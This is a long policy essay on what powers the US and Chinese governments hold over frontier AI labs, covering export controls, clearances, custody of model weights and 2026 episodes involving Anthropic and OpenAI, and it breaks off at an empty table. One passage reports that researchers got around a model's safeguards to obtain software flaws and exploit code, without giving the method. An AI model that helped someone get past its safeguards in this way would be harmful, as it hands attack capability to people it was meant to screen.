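Drug regulation is the usual model for approval before sale, and its history shows how a delay can become a veto. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company was still waiting when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling any new drug and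 to provide evidence that the drug worked.

But the ban on sales had not kept thalidomide away from Americans. While waiting for approval, the company gave the drug to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for research, and nearly 20,000 patients took it. So Congress also tightened the rules on experimental use, and a company now generally has to submit its plans and wait 30 days before it tests a new drug on people. A law on AI releases would have a similar gap if it ignored how the lab's own staff used a model before launch.

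Even the full regulatory system for medicines gives the government only a veto. The FDA can keep a drug off the market for years, but it cannot make a company invent one or continue selling one that loses money.

### Whom to sell to

Export licensing lets the government veto foreign sales. It does not let the government choose a lab's American customers, though a priority order under the DPA can put the government ahead of other customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines an export to include any "shipment or transmission out of the United States". Sending a model's weights, the numbers a lab sets in training, to a data centre abroad clearly fits that description. Whether selling access fits is less clear, because a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers and not the model.

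In the 1990s the US government's licensing of encryption exports affected how companies designed their software. Companies could generally export programs only with weak, 40-bit keys. Lotus, which made the office program Notes, used 64-bit keys in its American version and wanted to offer foreign customers more than 40 bits. In 1996 it got permission by attaching 24 of the 64 bits to each message in a form that only the National Security Agency could read. To break a message, the agency then had to search only 2⁴⁰ possible keys, about 17 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ that anyone else had to search.

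No official could have ordered Lotus to build that product, but Lotus wanted foreign customers, and the government could block sales to them unless Lotus agreed to its terms. An AI lab that earns much of its revenue abroad might similarly accept conditions on a model's design to get a licence, though a lab with mostly American customers could more easily refuse.

### Whom to hire

The government can't choose a private lab's employees. Even its power under the DPA to impose orders on a company doesn't cover "contracts of employment" (U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*). Officials can, however, stop particular people from doing particular work.

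Anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should normally leave decisions on clearances to the executive. Losing his clearance in 1954 ended the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's work as a government adviser on nuclear weapons, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study for another twelve years. The effect of losing a clearance therefore depends on how much of the employer's work is secret. At a lab with one small military team, a researcher could move to another project. If the lab's main training runs were classified, there might be little left for her to do.

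Export rules apply to sharing technology with foreign staff inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release*, even a conversation or a look at a screen can be a release. An engineer on a work visa might therefore need a licence before a colleague could explain a training method to her. She would no longer need one if she became a permanent resident, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens. The lab could still employ her without a licence, but the rule may make her much less useful to it.

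The Pentagon's rules on foreign ownership, control or influence apply to companies that want access to classified information. They count a foreign investor's power over management whether or not the investor uses it. If the Pentagon sees a risk, it can require changes before it grants access. In the strictest arrangements, a foreign owner gives its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. The owner usually keeps only rights that closely resemble protective rights, such as a say in selling or dissolving the company.

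BAE Systems, a British defence company, runs its large American subsidiary under a somewhat looser agreement. The parent can have representatives on the subsidiary's board, but they sit alongside Pentagon-approved American directors, who must keep classified work away from the parent. These rules give the government a veto over some directors and senior managers, and so some influence over every other decision. A lab can escape them by giving up classified contracts, which would be easy for a lab whose customers are mainly commercial but very costly for one that depended on the military.

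### What to publish

The powers over publication are strong but cover narrow subjects. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency thinks its publication would harm national security, even if the government had no part in the invention. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received such an order for an encryption device he had developed at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew it about two months later, after public protests. An AI lab can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and it may lose little by doing so, because it can keep its training methods and weights as trade secrets.

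The Atomic Energy Act applies even if nobody has filed an application. It restricts a category of information called "restricted data", which includes the design of nuclear weapons. The government's position is that such information is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private person. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used no classified documents. The ban lasted about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. The act could cover what an AI model has learned about nuclear weapons, but Congress would have to write a new law to make general methods of training AI secret in the same way.

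The First Amendment would probably limit such a law. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeal judges ruled by two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The panel held that source code could be protected speech, and it objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to adequate review by a court. The EU's Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares because they did limit officials in these ways.

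*Bernstein* would give an AI lab only limited help. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. The panel had also relied on programmers' use of source code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, since they are billions of numbers that only a computer can use. A court might well protect a paper about a new training method and still let the government require a licence before the lab posted the weights online.

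### What could the lab still do?

We can compare the five decisions by supposing that the state fully controls one and asking what the lab could still do.

Even if the state could forbid every release, the lab could keep training models and let its own staff use them. This matters more for an AI lab than for most companies, because the lab can use a better model to build the next one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes most of the daily work there as software development, which a good coding model speeds up. A long ban would still hurt the lab, because with only old models to sell, it might soon struggle to pay for the computing power it had agreed to buy. But in the meantime it could become considerably more capable without the public seeing anything new.

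If a state banned foreign sales, the lab could still sell at home. A ban on publication would hardly limit the lab, since it could sell access to a model while keeping the methods and weights secret. Control over ordinary hiring would take effect slowly, because the existing staff would remain.

Control of computing power is much harder to work around. A lab needs computing power to train and test models, use them internally and serve customers. A state that could cut the supply could stop projects without having to find out about each one. It might not even have to deal with the lab, because it could put pressure on chip suppliers or on the bodies that grant electricity connections and permits, as jhallard points out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that the big cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", since labs rely on them for training,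 deployment and security.

However, a state could set a lab's total computing power without deciding how the lab uses it. If officials halved the supply because they disliked one of the lab's products, the lab might cancel its safety research and keep the product. To prevent that, officials would need to approve the budget for each large project and know enough about the projects to judge them. EU merger law treats a veto over a company's budget as control for much the same reason.

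The power to appoint the chief executive requires less knowledge, and it gives its holder influence over all five decisions, since they all tend to begin with the executives. No general US statute gives the government this power at a private company, but the government can sometimes buy it. In March 2009 the Obama administration required General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign before it would consider giving the company more aid. The government was then only a lender and did not take its majority stake until July.

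A frontier lab would be an expensive company to influence in this way. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all DPA programmes in the 2027 financial year, less than half of what Anthropic alone had committed to pay within a year of September 2026. But a lab in financial trouble would have less choice, and jhallard imagines one giving the government board seats in exchange for a rescue.

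The five-part list is therefore incomplete, because it covers what a lab does but not who runs it or what resources it has. Of the powers considered so far, those over computing and over the choice of the lab's head would give a state the most control. American law provides neither in a form that officials have tested on an AI lab.

### Who holds the weights?

The Cairo Review would add custody, meaning possession of the systems themselves. It treats formal seizure of a company as only the extreme form of state control, and puts more emphasis on who keeps a model, who can use it and who can release it. A lab's most valuable product is a set of computer files, the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and a skilled team can retrain it. If the government had a copy and such a team, it could remove a model's refusals itself, without testing whether the DPA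 lets it order a lab to do so.

A state could stop a lab from using its model's weights by holding the only copy. If it held just a second copy, the lab could still use the first. Exclusive custody would also close the gap that a ban on release leaves open. American nuclear power is a precedent. From 1954 companies could own and run reactors under licence, but the government owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress changed the law in 1964. The companies owned the plants and employed the staff, but could not run a reactor without the government's fuel. A lab that had to borrow its weights from the government would be in a similar position.

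The government has no obvious power to take a lab's model weights. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The following year Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Officials also can't classify a lab's files at will. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, information can be classified only if it belongs to the government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control. Unless nuclear secrets are involved, a model that a lab builds for itself does not normally qualify. The government would therefore probably need the lab's consent or a new law to take exclusive custody of the weights.

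Security rules could give the state much of the same power less visibly. A rule meant to prevent theft might require weights to stay on guarded machines, away from the internet, which would also prevent the lab from publishing them. If only vetted staff could enter the building, officials would have a say in who did the research. If officials also had to approve each new use of the machines, they could veto any deployment, including to the lab's own staff. Whatever a security rule's aim, it is useful to ask the European Commission's question about public powers: how much of the company's strategy does the rule let the state determine?

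### Staff who can leave

A state could hold all of these powers and still fail to get the models it wanted, because it cannot seize what the researchers know. jhallard imagines a government forcing a lab to retrain a model. The staff do it, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior people resign within a month. Their teams need reorganising, investors get scared, and the government rescues the lab in return for board seats. By then the lab is no longer at the frontier. Even a copy of the best model would lose value quickly, as jhallard expects rivals to overtake it within about three months.

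This is one former employee's thought experiment, and each step might not lead to the next. But parts of it have happened elsewhere. In 1957 eight researchers left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, kept the laboratory, but it never became a commercial success. California still does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave.

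Resignations are a serious problem for a state that wants a lab to build something. They are much less of a problem when the state wants a project stopped, since they only hurt the state if the people who leave restart the project elsewhere.

The staff also need somewhere to go, as OpenAI's staff did when Microsoft offered them jobs. If a law covered every American lab, a researcher who objected to it would have to leave the field or the country, and export rules would restrict the technology she could take with her. Foreign staff may have even fewer options, because the government can delay their visas or make it easier to get one at a lab it favours. The threat to leave is therefore much stronger when the government puts pressure on one lab than when it regulates all of them.

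No single power is enough to direct a lab today. A state could probably stop a lab by cutting off its computing power. To make the lab build something new and difficult, the state would need some control over its computing power and leadership, and would have to persuade enough researchers to stay and work hard.

That last requirement may weaken. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard thinks this will gradually shift power from the researchers to the executives, who are easier for a government to influence. If a lab needs 200 irreplaceable people, they can resist the state by quitting. If 15 executives and many AI systems could do the same work, the state would have far fewer people to persuade. It would also gain more from holding the weights and the computers, because the models would increasingly contain the know-how that now leaves with the staff.

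## What has the US government made AI labs do without owning them?

In 2026 federal officials tried several of these powers on Anthropic and OpenAI. The table lists the main episodes, along with an earlier one in which two state governments set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

| Date | What officials wanted | Legal basis | What the lab did | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Safety and governance commitments from OpenAI | State supervision of charities | Agreed | When to deploy; who runs the lab |
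| February 2026 | Military use of Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes | A contract negotiation, backed by threats | Refused, and lost Pentagon work | Whom to sell to |
| From 2 June 2026 | Access to the most capable models before release | A voluntary scheme under an executive order | Anthropic promised more access; OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch | When to deploy |
| 12 June 2026 | No foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export controls | Withdrew both models from everyone, then changed a safeguard | When to deploy; whom to sell to; to a lesser extent, what to build and who can work on it |
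| 26 June 2026 | A limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None given | Complied | When to deploy; whom to sell to |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

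In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The threats are partly compatible, since an army can badly need a product and still distrust its maker. But an official who only wanted Claude out of military systems would have had no reason to threaten to force Anthropic to supply it.

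Amodei refused to give way. The government apparently dropped the first threat and carried out the second. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems about a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

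The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

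The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different rules and officials can have a plausible security reason for an action while also wanting to punish a critic.

Katsas's reasoning matters for measuring control because the risk he described came from Anthropic's power to decide how Claude behaves. A lab can change that behaviour in the next version, and a customer who depends on the model has to trust the lab not to. By this reasoning, a lab may lose military customers because it insists on keeping a decision about what to build. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made a similar concern general policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are controllable and operate in line with the law and government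 policies.

This is the clearest case of a lab refusing the government. The Pentagon acted largely as a big customer. It could stop buying and make its contractors stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, but it did not get the terms it had asked for. Anthropic could refuse partly because the contract was small, with a full value of about 0.3% of what Anthropic had committed to pay for computing and other supplies in the year from the end of September 2026. The designation may have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth, since it could also make commercial customers nervous. A lab that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

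### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

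The concern turned out to involve a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was no cause for alarm. In the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

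The government's account is much less detailed. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July by saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House beforehand. Kessler referred to the evaluation only in general terms, so outsiders can examine only Anthropic's case. Anthropic described its tests publicly, though it had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor.

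Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again to their respective users on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

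On paper, the order gave the government a veto over foreign access, but Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from American customers too because it could not verify users' nationality. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign engineers also could not lawfully use its best models without a licence. But nothing in Anthropic's description of the letter suggests that it stopped the company from training new models, or its American employees from using the existing ones.

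The order also changed the product. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary coding. Anthropic regarded the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work, so it probably would not have accepted the extra blocking without the order. Lotus made a similar bargain in the 1990s, when it changed its encryption to be allowed to sell abroad.

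Anthropic also made several wider promises. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign staff and computing power to joint work. It would also show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, which involves them slightly in the decision about what to publish. Bove reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could cover much more than cybersecurity, but the known changes all concern security and testing.

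Officials may have first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Bove cites a *Politico* report that Amodei had resisted such requests. If the report is right, Anthropic could refuse the requests but not the order that followed. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had sought a voluntary pause and given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide.

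Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security says the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The letter cited one provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and another on the risk that an item will reach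 military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both provisions were an awkward fit for the ban. A rule about the intelligence services of particular countries does not obviously justify a ban that covers, for example, a Canadian accountant. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers, not the model, so this use may not be an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

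The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the government's argument would succeed. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but exclude object code, which computers run. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. If that possibility does not make sharing a program an export, the possibility of distillation probably should not make sharing a model's answers an export either. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that particular answers might count as controlled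 technology if they help someone develop a controlled item. But in its letter, Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

The legal doubts made little difference to the government's power in June. Anthropic obeyed the day it received the letter. A lawsuit could have taken months, and the company would have risked penalties if it had kept the models available in the meantime. An order of uncertain legality can therefore work about as well as a lawful one if the company loses less by complying than by fighting. The doubts matter more for the future, because a lab facing a permanent ban would have much more reason to sue.

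### The voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their abilities in cyberattack and defence. A lab can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the lab and the government choose together. The public might have to wait longer, because the release that follows the 30 days is limited to those partners.

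The order also states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls Commerce's action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise. Legally, the action probably did not contradict it, because the clause limits only the voluntary scheme and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls.

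In practice, though, the export controls gave labs a strong reason to volunteer for review. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the executive order. The government would still have to find a legal basis each time it penalized a lab for not volunteering.

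By then OpenAI had already complied with a government request. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government the models' abilities beforehand and was limiting the launch because officials had asked. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to make the models openly available that day. On 8 July *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed that launch by at least twelve days.

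Altman's post is unusually good evidence that the request changed the outcome, because it describes what OpenAI would otherwise have done. It is less certain why OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress thinks the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and the timing makes that plausible. But OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step towards wider release. It may have shared some of the government's concern about cyberattacks, or thought good relations were worth a delay of a couple of weeks.

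Accounts also differ on how the first customers were selected. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. If OpenAI only sent officials a list, the government was monitoring its choice of customers, but if officials could remove names, they could veto OpenAI's customers at home as well as abroad, a power no export law gives them.

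### What the secret terms leave unknown

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The scheme was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed basic questions that remained open: which models it covers, who has seen its terms, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing could affect labs directly, because Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The ban would let the US government decide which other governments could examine a model before its public release.

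Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests for dangerous hacking abilities might help someone train a model to pass them while keeping the abilities. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in both Lawfare and the article for the Center for American Progress, so the two pieces don't independently support that description. It fits what happened to Mythos and GPT-5.6, because in each case the lab waited for officials to agree before widening access. It fits less well in law, because a company that sells a medicine without approval commits an offence. A lab that skipped the AI review might receive a letter from Commerce the same week, but it would break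 no rule in the executive order.

The unpublished terms could be fairly harmless, such as a timetable for tests and rules on confidentiality. They could also give officials wide discretion to refuse, making it easier for them to demand other things in return for consent, as with the golden share in US Steel. The Center for American Progress worries that officials might secretly demand changes to what models say about politics. It gives no example of this, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

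Even a review without any power to refuse would strengthen the government's position. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating labs may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. An official who has studied a model for 30 days depends less on the lab's account of it and can judge much better whether to use the government's other powers. The service also notes that a voluntary scheme misses any important developer that declines to take part.

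### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained their conditions more openly. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both officials are responsible for seeing that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. They could have gone to court to try to stop OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They agreed not to oppose it in return for written commitments, which they made public. The main ones were that

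- the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors;
- the nonprofit's safety committee could order the company to reduce risks, and could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds;
- on safety and security, the company's directors would consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders;
- OpenAI would give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

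OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state, much as US Steel has to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh.

Neither attorney general can approve or block a model under these terms, but they used their power over a single transaction to determine who inside OpenAI could block one. The conditions resemble Nippon Steel's promise to invest in US Steel, because in both cases a government with one chance to stop a deal used it to obtain commitments that lasted long after the deal. The OpenAI conditions reach further into the lab's decision-making than the limited release of GPT-5.6 did, but they leave each decision to people the state did not choose.

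How well this works depends on whether the nonprofit is independent of the company. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had nearly the same members. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee and could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. A director who serves on both boards might have to halt a release they had supported at the company. The attorneys general could enforce the commitments if OpenAI broke them, but they would find it much harder to challenge a committee that reviewed a dangerous model and honestly decided to allow its release.

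### Proposals for a public stake

The government owned no part of the lab in any of these episodes, though some proposals from 2026 would change that. OpenAI reportedly discussed a public stake of 5%, and President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed a version of the idea.

Even if a stake of that size carried votes, they would bring little control, because OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust and founders already have the power to choose the directors. A stake without votes would give the public a share of the profits but no formal say. In either case, any control would have to come from rights attached to the stake, such as a board seat, access to information or a veto over particular decisions. The government has a much larger stake in Intel but only limited freedom in how it votes, while its share in US Steel has no economic value and carries a long list of vetoes.

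A stake might make the government more reluctant to use the powers it already has. Microsoft's stake in October 2025 implied that 5% of OpenAI was worth about $25 billion. If blocking a major release cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would lose about $2.5 billion. That is small relative to the federal budget, but a fund that paid dividends to voters could create political pressure to allow the release.

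## Where do the tests place a frontier AI lab?

A public stake in an AI lab is still a proposal, so this section starts with a leading American lab in which the US government owns no shares. The table gives the likely result for such a lab under each of the main tests, using Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 as models. The results are predictions because courts and agencies have not ruled on most of these questions.

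| Test | Likely verdict | Deciding fact | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | No state control | The government has no votes and chooses no directors | A right to choose most of the board |
| US securities law | Probably no state control | The managers still direct the lab's general policies | A standing power over strategy or leadership, whatever its source |
| Accounting (IFRS 10) | No state control | The government has no investor's returns and cannot direct research or sales | Gaining both |
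| UK merger law | Outside the test, despite real influence | Officials' leverage comes from public law, not from a business | A state-owned supplier that could press the lab on strategy |
| EU merger law | No state control | Officials have no say over the budget, business plan or senior managers | A veto over any of them |
| WTO, public body | Private | The lab exercises no governmental authority | A governmental task, with signs of meaningful control |
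| State responsibility | The lab's acts are its own | The government does not run its operations | Instructions for a particular operation, for that operation only |
| US Constitution, *Lebron* | Private | Private founders created the lab | Very little, short of Congress setting up a new company |
| US Constitution, *Blum* | Most decisions are private | Officials do not coerce most decisions | Coercion or significant encouragement, for that decision only |
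| National accounts | Private | The government appoints nobody, and no rule dictates the whole business | A power to direct the board, or case-by-case consent to the lab's main activities |
| OECD definition of a state-owned enterprise | Not state-owned | The government has no votes and no equivalent power | A majority of the votes, or control equivalent to it |

### Secure verdicts and close calls

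Under the company-law test, the government could buy every Anthropic share on the market and still not control the company. The founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust would still elect four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that changing this structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

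Whether a company counts as state-owned depends a good deal on whose definition applies. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* quotes the OECD's definition, which covers companies where the state ultimately owns most of the voting shares or has an equivalent degree of control. Indonesian law requires the state to own at least 51% of the shares directly. That excludes the French oil company Maurel & Prom, because Indonesia holds its 71% stake through Pertamina, its state-owned oil company. Under a definition that counts only direct ownership, a state could make an AI lab look private in the same way, by holding its shares through another company.

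Under UK merger law, a company that could do what federal officials did in June 2026 would probably have material influence over Anthropic and OpenAI, since both labs changed when they offered their models and to whom. But the law concerns businesses that come under common ownership or control, and a department using its legal powers is not a business.

The tests that apply to single acts are easier to meet. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. If the agency instructed them in a particular operation, their work on it could count as an act of the United States, while Anthropic remained a private company in its other work. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is a close case under *Blum*. A customer who lost access would have to show that the government's request amounted to coercion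 or significant encouragement, and the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier would support that argument. The customer would also have to identify a constitutional right that the launch violated, and it is not obvious which right that would be.

The national accounts treat dependence on a public customer as an indicator of state control. Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab can have military contracts without depending on them. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and the company still sold its shares to the public five months later.

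All these tests give the same result, but they are not independent evidence. Most of them look for votes, appointments or contracts, and several deliberately exclude a government's ordinary powers as a lawmaker and regulator. Officials relied mainly on those powers in 2026. A lab can therefore be private under every test in the table while the government has considerable influence over when the lab releases a model.

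### A score for each decision

A graded measure can include powers that the legal tests leave out. The one below is an illustration, not an established index. It scores a state's strongest power over each of a lab's five main decisions:

- 0: the state has no power over the decision;
- 1: the lab must inform the state;
- 2: the state can delay the decision;
- 3: the state can veto it;
- 4: the state can direct it.

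The score is a range when a power has a disputed legal basis, rests on unconfirmed reports or covers only part of a decision. The low end leaves that power out, and the high end counts it in full.

The table scores each state's powers over a private lab in its own country. The Chinese example is a lab that lets anyone download its models, as DeepSeek does.

| Decision | American lab | Chinese lab |
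|---|---|---|
| What to build | 1–4: officials can demand information, and might be able to order a retrained model | 1–3: a Party committee can report the lab's plans, and officials have reportedly told companies not to buy a chip |
| When to deploy | 1–3: officials can demand safety-test results, and can use export controls to take a model off the market, on disputed grounds | 3: a public service needs a security assessment and registration |
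| Whom to sell to | 2–4: government orders can push other customers back, and can compel sales to the government itself | 0–3: export registration covers transfers of a model but not online access |
| Whom to hire | 0–3: clearances and export licences limit who can do some of the work | 0–3: officials can review the posting of experts abroad, and reportedly restrict travel |
| What to publish | 0–3: secrecy laws cover a few subjects, and posting a model's weights might need a licence | 1–3: the lab registers before it releases a model openly, and draft rules would allow a refusal |

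The American scores of 1 for building and deployment come from the Defense Production Act. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the act requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the power is still in the statute.

The American lab's low scores add up to 4 (1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0) and its high scores to 17 (4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3), so its average across the five scores is between 0.8 and 3.4. The Chinese lab's totals are 5 and 15, so its average is between 1.0 and 3.0. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the averages don't show which state has more power over its labs.

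The separate scores are more informative. Every score of 3 or more in the table, except China's 3 for deployment, depends on a power that the state may not have. The US government may well have a veto over releases, but a court could decide that it does not.

The Chinese state scores lower than the American one on control over what a lab builds. The Defense Production Act is a published law that lets officials compel companies to do things, and the evidence on Chinese AI labs includes no comparable order to build a particular model. Beijing would not necessarily find such an order harder to give, because a scale based on documented powers tends to underrate a state that rarely needs to write them down. In 2010, Chinese officials froze the price of cooking oil without any legal power to do so, and a lab that received a similar call might comply just as quickly.

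The American score also depends heavily on one statute. If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December and Congress does not revive it, the score for what to build would fall to 0, as would the low ends of the ranges for deployment and customers. The government could at most veto customers. The average would then lie between 0 and 2.4, although nothing at the labs would have changed.

### Scoring the powers that states have used

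The next table uses the same scale and the same rule for ranges, but counts only what officials have actually done to AI companies.

| Decision | American labs | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
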